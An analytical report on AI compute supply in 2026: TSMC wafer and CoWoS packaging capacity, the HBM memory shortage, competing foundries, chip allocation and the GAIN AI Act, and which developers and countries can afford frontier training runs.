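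Unmet demand is harder to quantify. Maruccia reports in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* that in early 2026 TSMC turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs. Maruccia also reports that Wei had estimated that TSMC's most advanced capacity was about a third of what customers wanted.

Customers' requests probably overstate the gap, since several companies may be planning to win the same business. Wei said in July that every customer was telling the truth as it saw it, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own forecast by talking to the cloud companies that buy its customers' chips. It also checks the buildings, racks and power supply of their data centres, so that its chips do not end up in storage, and has sent a team to the United States to look at power supply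 and construction.

After these checks, TSMC still finds that demand exceeds supply and expects 2027 to be tighter than 2026, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026). TSMC has reasons to talk up demand, but it is also investing tens of billions of dollars based on this forecast. Its total capacity has grown by only about 5 to 9 per cent a year. Most of the new capacity will be at the leading edge, where growth can be much faster, but Wei told shareholders in June that even the additional fabs in Arizona would not satisfy American customers.

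### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

Besides TSMC, only Samsung and Intel make chips near the leading edge in large volumes. Both have EUV machines, experienced engineers and an incentive to win over TSMC's disappointed customers.

Samsung began 3 nm production in 2022, before TSMC, but lost customers because of low yields. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips from Samsung's new fab in Texas, the clearest sign so far that a large buyer will risk using Samsung. Samsung's memory profits give it plenty of money to invest. It plans to use High-NA machines in volume production from 2028, first for memory and later for logic.

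Intel is furthest ahead with High-NA and has exposed more than a million wafers with it. TechInsights reports that Intel is now making the first high-volume logic product to use the technology. Intel plans to use it for its 14A process from 2028. The US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel in August 2025, and several American chip designers have held talks with Intel or Samsung. But most of Intel's advanced wafers still go into its own processors, and it has not yet shown that it can make large accelerator dies for other companies at competitive yields. Wei does not regard TSMC's later adoption of High-NA as a disadvantage, because the machines will be more mature and cheaper to run by 2030.

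Rapidus is much further behind. The Japanese government and a group of large companies set it up in 2022 to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido with technology from IBM. It produced its first working test transistors in 2025 and was then aiming for volume production in 2027. Unlike Samsung and Intel, it has never run an advanced process in volume, so it will have to learn in its first years of production what TSMC learned from making phone chips.

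An accelerator designer that starts redesigning its chips now could therefore realistically move part of its production to Samsung or Intel within a few years. Neither could replace TSMC at short notice, although a foundry with a process already running could probably take on a new design in much less than the five years that Wei estimates for a new technology. Adding foundries would not reduce dependence on ASML, because Samsung, Intel and Rapidus all need its EUV machines.

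Elon Musk's planned Terafab factory in Texas may test whether a wealthy newcomer can make advanced chips without TSMC. In October 2026 Musk wrote on social media that TSMC might sublease part of the site, "but nothing more than that". TSMC's C.C. Wei then told investors that the two sides were discussing cooperation, but that TSMC would have to run any fab they shared.

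## Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory

A processor die can be used to train a model only after a packaging line has connected it to memory that supplies data fast enough to keep the die from sitting idle. Since 2023, packaging and memory have each at times limited accelerator output more than the supply of dies has.

### Why the memory sits beside the processor

Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. It therefore has to perform about 300 operations on each byte it fetches, or part of the processor sits idle. Training can reach that level because the chip applies the same model weights to many pieces of text at once. With twelve modules of ordinary server memory, which would supply only about 0.6 trillion bytes a second, the chip would have to perform more than 1,600 operations per byte.

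The speed of a memory connection depends on how many wires it has and how fast each one carries data:

bytes per second = data wires × bits per second on each wire / 8

An ordinary DDR5 module has 64 data wires. With each wire carrying 6.4 billion bits a second, the module supplies about 51 gigabytes a second. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, has 2,048 data wires. With each carrying 8 billion bits a second, the stack supplies about 2,050 gigabytes a second. That is 40 times as much, and nearly all of the gain comes from the extra wires. A normal circuit board has no room for thousands of wires between two chips, so designers place the memory within millimetres of the processor and connect the two through an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with very fine wiring.

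### How manufacturers build an HBM stack

HBM is made of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Memory makers etch thousands of narrow holes into each DRAM wafer and fill them with copper to form vertical conductors, called through-silicon vias. They grind the wafer until it is a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, cut it into dies, and bond eight, twelve or sixteen dies in a stack on a base die that transfers data to and from the processor. A finished HBM4 stack is about three-quarters of a millimetre tall.

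Thin silicon bends and cracks easily, and one bad joint can ruin every die in the stack. If each layer has a 99 per cent chance of bonding correctly, an eight-layer stack succeeds 92 per cent of the time and a twelve-layer stack 89 per cent (0.99¹²). These losses add to those from dies that fail in the fab. The vertical conductors also take up space, and Micron has estimated that a given amount of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, uses about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary DDR5.

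### How CoWoS joins the parts

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which roughly describes the order of assembly. In the original version, CoWoS-S, TSMC uses older lithography equipment to print the interposers' wiring on a silicon wafer, and adds copper conductors that run through the silicon. High-precision machines bond processor dies and HBM stacks onto this wafer. TSMC then fills the gaps with resin, grinds the back of the wafer to expose the conductors and cuts it into units. It mounts each unit on an organic substrate, a small board that carries power and signals, and tests the result.

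Interposers are mostly custom-made because their wiring depends on the number, size and position of the dies and stacks, as Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* explains. The largest exceed the 26 by 33 mm area that a lithography machine can expose at once, so manufacturers must stitch several exposures together. Nvidia's Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, a newer version of CoWoS that has small silicon bridges in an organic layer instead of one large silicon sheet.

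TSMC now mass-produces packages 5.5 times the size of that exposure area, with up to twelve HBM stacks. The company puts their yield at more than 98 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. A package with two processor dies and twelve stacks has 14 parts, and each must attach correctly about 99.86 per cent of the time to reach a yield of 98 per cent. Doubling the number of parts at the same success rate would lower the yield to 96 per cent.

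TSMC plans to keep enlarging its packages, to 9.5 times the area of a single lithography exposure in 2027 and 14 times in 2028, when they would hold 20 memory stacks. Going by area alone, a 300 mm wafer has room for fewer than 15 interposers of the current largest size and fewer than six of the 2028 size. Packaging capacity measured in wafers can therefore rise quickly while the number of finished packages rises much less.

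### The 2023 shortage

In September 2023, Nvidia's customers were waiting months for GPUs. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told Nikkei that the cause was "the shortage of our CoWoS capacity", TSMC's advanced packaging process, rather than a shortage of chips. Demand for CoWoS had tripled in a year. TSMC was meeting about 80 per cent of its customers' needs, and Liu expected the shortage to ease within 18 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC: Shortage of Nvidia's AI GPUs to Persist for 1.5 Years*. The company was adding tools at existing sites, expected to double capacity by the end of 2024 and planned a new $2.9 billion packaging plant.

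Increasing capacity by 25 per cent would have closed that gap if demand had stayed the same. By October 2024, TSMC was on course to double capacity that year and again in 2025, TechSpot reports, but it still couldn't keep up with orders. Liu's 18 months ended in March 2025, yet that October TSMC's managers still described capacity for both AI wafers and packaging as very tight, according to VectorShift's summary of their call with analysts.

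TSMC's growth figures suggest that the shortage persisted because demand was growing about as fast as capacity. In May 2026 the company projected that demand for AI accelerator wafers would grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, TrendForce reports, which is about 82 per cent a year. It expected CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80 per cent a year from 2022 to 2027. When supply and demand grow at the same rate, the percentage shortfall stays the same. The research firm Counterpoint estimated in September 2026 that CoWoS supply would fall about 20 per cent short of demand that year, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC Taps GlobalFoundries In $2B AI Chip Deal*. Liu had described the same shortfall three years earlier.

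Epoch AI estimates that memory replaced packaging as the tightest constraint after early 2025, about when Liu had expected the packaging shortage to ease. But packaging was still scarce, and it would have become the limit again if memory makers had caught up.

### CoWoS capacity in late 2026

TSMC doesn't publish its monthly CoWoS capacity, so the usual figures come from analysts, toolmakers and the Taiwanese press. Estimates for 2026 in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* and on the Italian site TecnoAndroid differ by more than 20,000 wafers a month, possibly because only TecnoAndroid's is explicitly for the end of the year. The 2027 figure in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) comes from market talk.

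| Measure | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly capacity, 2026 | More than 106,000 wafers | Industry estimate (Tom's Hardware) |
| Monthly capacity, end of 2026 | 130,000 wafers | Press report (TecnoAndroid) |
| Monthly capacity, 2027 | At least 200,000 wafers | Market talk (Chen) |
| Monthly capacity, 2027 target | 227,000 wafers | Industry estimate (Tom's Hardware) |
| Monthly capacity, end of 2028 | 260,000 wafers | Press report (TecnoAndroid) |
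| CoWoS price increase | Up to 20%, under consideration | Supply-chain report, unconfirmed by TSMC |
| Capacity growth, 2022 to 2027 | More than 80% a year | TSMC statement |

The estimates for 2027 at least imply growth close to TSMC's own rate. In December 2024 TrendForce relayed an estimate of 35,000 wafers a month, and reaching 200,000 to 227,000 in 2027 would take growth of 79 to 86 per cent a year. Outside forecasts have tended to be too low. In June 2025 DIGITIMES expected 88,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, well below any of the current estimates.

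Forecasts of when the shortage will ease have also slipped. In June 2026, investors cited in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) expected the shortfall to halve to 10 per cent by the end of the year. By September, Counterpoint did not expect it to fall to that level until 2027. In July, suppliers of packaging tools were quoting lead times of at least seven to nine months while they waited for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders.

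Testing takes up more capacity with each GPU generation. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long as Hopper. At the upper estimate, machines that can test 700 Hopper GPUs a day could test only 100 Rubin GPUs.

### The memory shortage of 2026

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in the same factories as ordinary DRAM. SK Hynix has nearly half of the HBM market, according to Nomura data cited in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). Its lead may be shrinking, since the investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung earned more from HBM in the third quarter of 2026.

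SK hynix told investors in October that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*. The company counted sales still under negotiation as well as signed contracts. Its long-term agreements with 14 large customers cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to SK hynix (2026). The company also said customers had requested more than twice what it could supply.

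Some of those requests may be phantom orders, but the contracts make it expensive to inflate orders. They include deposits and keep prices within an agreed range, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted, supply-limited business*, suggests that such agreements are replacing the industry's usual boom-and-bust cycle, at least for now. SK Hynix expects shortages to last through 2030. With an operating margin of 80 per cent, it has an incentive to encourage that belief, but it also plans to invest much more in 2027.

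Ordinary memory became scarce because makers moved capacity to HBM and server memory. TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 45 to 50 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). In *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), it forecast a further rise of 13 to 18 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. That forecast was probably too low, since SK Hynix's average DRAM price, which includes HBM, rose by more than 25 per cent in the quarter. Laptop and phone makers raised their prices, and phone production fell.

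TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise by 10 to 15 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2026 and then more slowly in each half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Its quarterly ranges for 2027 add up to a rise of 8 to 31 per cent over the year, so memory would remain extremely expensive.

High prices for ordinary memory also give memory makers more pricing power over AI companies. In the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of server DDR5 began to earn more than a wafer of HBM, according to Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms as DDR5 RDIMMs Beat HBM Profitability*. If an accelerator designer refuses a higher price for HBM, the memory maker can use the wafers for DDR5 and earn more.

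TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47 per cent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, while total spending rises by half. Spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would then fall by about 9 per cent, from 53 to 48 per cent of the 2026 total. That fall is hard to reconcile with TSMC's expectation that the shortage of its chips will worsen in 2027, so the 68 per cent estimate is probably too high.

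Buyers are already finding ways to use less memory. Nvidia is reportedly considering eight-layer HBM stacks instead of twelve-layer ones for its Rubin Ultra GPUs. With the same memory dies, each GPU would have a third less memory, but the same supply would equip 50 per cent more GPUs, as IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张* (2026) explains. Each unit of memory would cost 10 to 20 per cent more, because the cost of the base die would be spread over fewer layers. SK Hynix confirmed that some customers were moving to shorter stacks and said that larger dies in the next generation, HBM4E, would make up for much of the lost capacity.

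New plants will add supply gradually. SK Hynix's M15X plant in Cheongju should reach full capacity at the end of 2026, and its first fab in Yongin is due to start up in 2027. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that the company is bringing forward construction of the buildings at Yongin and at another Cheongju plant, M17, but will open the clean rooms in stages and install tools as demand requires. The staged approach protects the company from a glut if AI spending falls, but it also means a new building won't necessarily bring a matching increase in supply.

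### Alternatives to TSMC's packaging

Intel's EMIB-T is the closest rival to CoWoS. Intel sets small silicon bridges into the organic substrate, instead of using a full-size interposer, and mounts the processor dies and memory on top. TecnoAndroid describes the design as well suited to custom AI chips from companies such as Google and Amazon. Taiwanese analysts estimate that Intel will have capacity equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. That would be about 7 to 9 per cent of TSMC's reported target for 2027 and 15 to 17 per cent of its expected capacity at the end of 2028.

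In July 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said EMIB-T was meeting its yield and reliability targets and that Intel was preparing for customer production in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers If Intel's Advanced Packaging Ramp-Up Falls Short*. Intel has yet to show that EMIB-T can match CoWoS on the largest packages in high volume. TSMC's C.C. Wei said in October that no other company could make packages of five exposure areas in real production.

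Even so, TSMC has welcomed the competition. Most of its income comes from processor wafers, and it can sell more of these when Intel packages more accelerators. Packaging brought in about 10 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and the company is spending 10 to 20 per cent of its 2026 investment budget on packaging, testing, photomasks and other items combined. Wei also hinted in October that TSMC would help customers who chose EMIB-T and then could not get enough of it.

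The Taiwanese companies ASE, SPIL, Powertech and KYEC have begun to receive some of the orders that TSMC can't handle, according to DonanımHaber's *TSMC talebe yetişemiyor*. These companies, known as OSATs, assemble, package and test chips for other firms. Using them eases the shortage but keeps the work concentrated in Taiwan.

American packaging capacity will take longer. TSMC makes Blackwell dies in Arizona but has to fly them to Taiwan until they can be packaged in the United States. It has hired Amkor to provide CoWoS-compatible packaging there from 2028 and expects to open its own Arizona packaging plant in 2029, according to The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York*.

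GlobalFoundries signed a five-year, $2 billion contract with TSMC in October 2026 to make interposers for CoWoS-S in Malta, New York. CNA's *GlobalFoundries to make key AI chip component for TSMC* reports that production should begin to increase in the first half of 2028. The contract is worth an average of $100 million a quarter, whereas packaging earned TSMC about $4.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 if it still brings in 10 per cent of the company's revenue. The contract gives TSMC a second source of interposers, but it does not let accelerator designers bypass TSMC, because GlobalFoundries will work as TSMC's subcontractor and the contract does not cover bonding, final assembly or testing.

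### A bottleneck that keeps moving

Since 2023, the industry has named each of the three main steps (wafer production, packaging and memory) as the limit. Liu blamed packaging that year, and Epoch AI estimates that memory became the limit after early 2025. In January 2026, Wei named the supply of TSMC's wafers as the main bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By July, Wei was calling packaging a limit on customers' growth, and in October SK Hynix reported requests for twice the memory it could supply.

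All of these accounts could be accurate. Buyers try to secure matching quantities of all three inputs, so a small change can shift the bottleneck from one input to another. For example, enough memory for 100 accelerators with twelve-layer stacks is enough for 150 with eight-layer stacks. If there is only enough packaging for 120, switching to eight-layer stacks would make packaging the bottleneck.

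In late 2026, memory is probably the tightest step. When a designer reduces the memory in its own product to make more units, it accepts a worse product, which is stronger evidence of a shortage than claims from suppliers, who tend to stress the scarcity of whatever they sell.

Packaging looks more like a recurring bottleneck than a lasting chokepoint. TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market by Akimitsu's figures and could badly hurt a customer today by refusing to package its chips. But packaging lines need no EUV machines and cost less per unit of capacity than leading-edge fabs. Existing factories can also be converted, as TSMC did with one it bought from the display maker Innolux. Intel, Amkor and ASE could offer a large customer a partial alternative to TSMC by 2028, although the customer would have to redesign its package and would still need processor dies from a foundry.

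High-bandwidth memory is harder to replace than advanced packaging because a new supplier would need an advanced memory fab as well as stacking lines. Three companies based in two countries make nearly all of it. The United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024.

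## Who gets the chips and who can train a frontier model

TSMC, the chip designers and the cloud companies divide a limited supply of accelerators among buyers who want far more. How much a shortage hurts a developer depends first on how many chips it needs.

### How many chips one training run takes

Suppose a run needs C operations in total. If each chip has a rated speed of s operations a second and achieves a share u of that speed over t seconds, then:

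chips = C / (s × u × t)

Take a run of 10^27 FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Assume that it achieves 40 per cent of that in a large cluster and that the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10^27 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 322,000 chips

Training a model with Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take half as many chips, about 161,000, over the same 90 days. A developer with only 100,000 chips would need about 145 days.

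Newer accelerators bring the number down. NVIDIA reports a record of 1,648 trillion operations a second per GPU on its GB300 system, in training the open Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. That is a speed achieved in practice, so the 40 per cent factor drops out:

10^27 / (1.648 × 10^15 × 7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 78,000 chips

A manufacturer's record speed is close to a best case. At half that speed, the run would need 156,000 GPUs. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, had earlier told Transformer that a run of this size would take at least 200,000 GPUs.

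Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at about $25,000 and its rated power at 700 watts. A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, because servers, networks and cooling also use power. The 322,000 chips would therefore cost about $8 billion, excluding servers and buildings, and need a site with about 450 megawatts of power.

The 78,000 GB300s would fill about 1,080 racks. At a little over 100 kilowatts each, the racks would draw about 110 megawatts, or roughly 140 with cooling. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) data centre in Memphis, will cost $58 billion when complete and hold 1,531 megawatts of computing hardware. At that rate, $38 million a megawatt of hardware, the GB300s and their building would cost about $4.2 billion.

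| Run | Hardware | Chips for 90 days | Site power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | H100 at 40% | 322,000 | 450 MW | $8.0 billion (chips only) |
| 10^27 FLOP | GB300 at record speed | 78,000 | 140 MW | $4.2 billion (whole site) |
| Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | H100 at 40% | 161,000 | 225 MW | $4.0 billion (chips only) |
| Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | GB300 at record speed | 39,000 | 70 MW | $2.1 billion (whole site) |

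A developer that rents pays only for the months it uses. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Ninety days at that rate would cost $3.7 billion. Epoch suspects that Anthropic is paying well above the usual price.

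Many leading models need much less compute. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that most of its frontier models took no more than 10^26 FLOP each to train. A commenter points out that the statement covers only most of the models Anthropic released this year, so the largest may have taken more. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, or 8,000 GB300s at record speed.

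The cost of the final training run understates the cost of competing, though. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch had earlier found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and that other developers followed the same pattern. A company that could pay for only one large run would have to get its design right without the experiments its rivals can run.

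### How TSMC and Nvidia divide the supply

According to Maruccia, TSMC allots production using customers' annual forecasts. Even Nvidia and Broadcom don't get all they ask for. Broadcom still shipped about 65 per cent more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, roughly 800,000 chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

A new chip designer would have trouble getting enough advanced packaging and memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production. TSMC could in principle give AI more wafers by making fewer phone and computer chips, but packaging and memory have no such reserve because those four companies already take nearly all of both.

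Nvidia made about half of the AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and its chips supplied more than 66 per cent of AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. Four or five customers have accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue since 2024, Epoch AI reports, based on Nvidia's disclosures.

How Nvidia chooses among its buyers is harder to establish. Large buyers can promise repeat orders and have sites ready, so serving them first carries little risk. But Google and Amazon also design competing chips, which gives Nvidia a reason to keep other cloud companies well supplied. Nvidia also decides how to divide production capacity among its own chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from the older H200, which it had been making for China, to its new Rubin chips because American demand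 was strong.

### Prepayment, rental and in-house chips

Buyers secure a place in the queue by committing money early. SK Hynix takes deposits for memory, and TSMC may charge a premium for wafers beyond a customer's original allocation. AI developers make similar commitments to cloud companies. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google and added the cloud company CoreWeave as a supplier.

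Long contracts put smaller developers at a disadvantage even when they would pay the same hourly price. A start-up may have the money for 90 days on 30,000 GPUs, but it can't credibly promise to pay for them for five years.

Google and Amazon avoid Nvidia's profit margin by designing their own chips. In Epoch AI's data, Google paid its suppliers a little over $4,000 for a 2024 TPU with about 93 per cent of an H100's computing power. Per unit of compute, that is less than a fifth of the H100's price. For Amazon's Trainium2, the figure is about a quarter. These figures make both companies' chips look cheaper than they are, because they exclude design spending and rely on rated speeds. Like Nvidia's chips, the in-house chips are made by TSMC and use the same kinds of memory and packaging, so they affect who gets the scarce parts more than how many there are.

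### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 some US senators tried to write the order of the queue into law. The GAIN AI Act, which the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren sponsored, would have applied to chipmakers seeking licences to export advanced chips. Mondaq lists four things that a chipmaker would have had to certify:

- It had offered US customers first refusal on the chips.
- It had no backlog of US orders and did not expect the export to create one.
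- Foreign customers were not getting better prices or terms than US customers.
- Foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with US companies outside their own home market.

Supporters argued that American researchers and companies could not use advanced chips that were sold abroad. Warren said the measure would keep small businesses and start-ups from waiting behind China's technology giants. Opponents replied that claims of a domestic shortage were exaggerated, and that strict controls would drive America's partners towards rival suppliers. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* compared the bill with the Biden administration's diffusion rule on chip exports, which the Trump administration had cancelled before companies had to comply.

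Companies mostly took the side that suited their business. Microsoft, a large buyer of chips, backed the GAIN AI Act, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that White House adviser David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the bill.

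The Senate passed the measure 77 to 20 in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). The House version had no such provision, and lawmakers left the measure out of the final text in December. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called the outcome a major success for Nvidia's lobbyists.

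Supporters of the bill were right about the shortage. IFP reports that American cloud companies lack the compute to meet demand and face growing backlogs for Nvidia's newest chips. It also argues that the United States loses more computing power than China gains from each H200 exported, because the same factory capacity could have made a more powerful chip. IFP says this holds only while capacity is short. The 250,000 H200s that Nvidia had made for China are as fast as H100s, so they equal about three-quarters of the chips in the 10^27 FLOP example.

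The bill would have been less likely to help start-ups. A right of first refusal does not lower the price of chips or provide a building to house them, and the largest American cloud companies could have bought all the chips that exporters would have had to offer American buyers first.

### Who owns and uses AI compute

Epoch AI compares different chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. It reports that, by this measure, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about 25 per cent, three-quarters of it from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

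The companies that train the best-known models do not always own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use part of their parent companies' fleets, which also run advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, a cloud business. SpaceXAI mainly uses its own sites. The last column here shows how long each developer would need for a 10^27 FLOP training run if it stopped all other work and its chips ran at the same 40 per cent of rated speed.

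| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Days for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 17 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 18 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 24 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 29 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 47 |

No developer would stop serving its users for a month, and these chips are spread across many places. Still, all five had enough hardware for such a run by the end of 2025, with much of their fleets left over.

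The five leading laboratories together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that around 16 million were working worldwide if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six, so the five used between 38 and 51 per cent. The rest went to smaller developers, open models, and work such as ranking social media posts. Many AI chips are therefore outside the leading laboratories, but they are spread among many owners and most are already in use.

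The distribution by country is far more lopsided. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. These figures are based on where the chips are located, and American companies own some of the chips in other countries.

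Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. The slowdown may partly reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales when the data ended.

### The largest data centres

The largest data centres have grown even faster than chip sales. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware. Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Most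 of these data-centre estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Colossus 2 has less electrical power than New Carlisle but more computing capacity, because its chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle cost about $35 billion and has the computing capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s. If used for nothing else, it could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 41 days.

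Larger sites are planned. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, and New Carlisle 1,925. The five largest planned sites that Epoch tracks are all in the United States. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### Who can train at the frontier

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI can train frontier models on hardware that they or their parent companies own. Microsoft and Amazon certainly have enough chips to do so, although Epoch AI has no good estimate of how much compute their own model teams use.

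OpenAI and Anthropic show that a developer can reach the frontier without owning the chips. They are vulnerable because some of their suppliers are also competitors. Google rents compute to both companies while training Gemini, and SpaceX rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic. A supplier could decline to renew a contract, but both developers rent from several cloud companies. Cloud computing is one of the less concentrated layers of the AI supply chain on Akimitsu's index.

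Well-funded smaller developers can rent enough compute for a single large run. The first model Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Each year more companies can obtain a given amount of compute, but frontier models also use more. Renting for a single run also exposes a developer to price increases, such as the rise of about 30 per cent in hourly GPU prices in the first months of 2026.

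Universities and most small firms can do neither. A university with 1,000 H100s would need about 79 years to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP. In 90 days it could perform 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/160 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Academic researchers can still study and adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best of these were about four months behind the best closed models in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

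Many governments are in a similar position. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that governments' and universities' share of computing power had shrunk, and that Britain, Germany and Japan now play only a marginal role. A rich state could afford the $4 billion site in the example above. Keeping up would be much harder, because if the study's trends continue, the leading system in 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, about eleven times San Diego's average use. A state may also need Washington's permission to buy large numbers of American chips.

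### Capital, electricity, staff and data

Chip supply is only one possible reason for this pattern, and for most of those left out the more immediate one is a lack of money. Even if TSMC doubled its output, a university could not spend several billion dollars on accelerators. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses a workshop where experts named both capital and export controls as barriers that shut out smaller economies. A two-day workshop can't measure which matters more, but the costs above suggest that a lack of capital would exclude most countries even without controls. A lack of capital also holds back Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would struggle to match American spending even if they could buy any chip. Some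 of them also rent chips abroad.

Access to electricity matters much more than its price. A 450-megawatt site uses about 970,000 megawatt-hours in 90 days. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, that costs $78 million, or 1 per cent of the price of the H100s it would power. A developer could easily pay several times as much, but a site with no grid connection can't run chips unless it generates its own power, as the largest projects plan to do. North America accounts for 80 per cent of the power that developers of giant data centres proposed in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), so new sites are unlikely to spread compute more evenly between regions soon. Many proposals on that scale may never go ahead.

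Skilled researchers are scarce enough that Mark Zuckerberg personally delivered soup to some whom Meta wanted to hire, and offered them enormous pay packages. But pay can't be the largest cost at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown, because chips and computing time make up 54 to 62 per cent of their spending. Open-weight models lag only a short time behind the frontier, which is further evidence that know-how spreads. A team without that know-how would waste many of its chips, but even a skilled team needs chips to train a frontier model, though it can do useful research without them.

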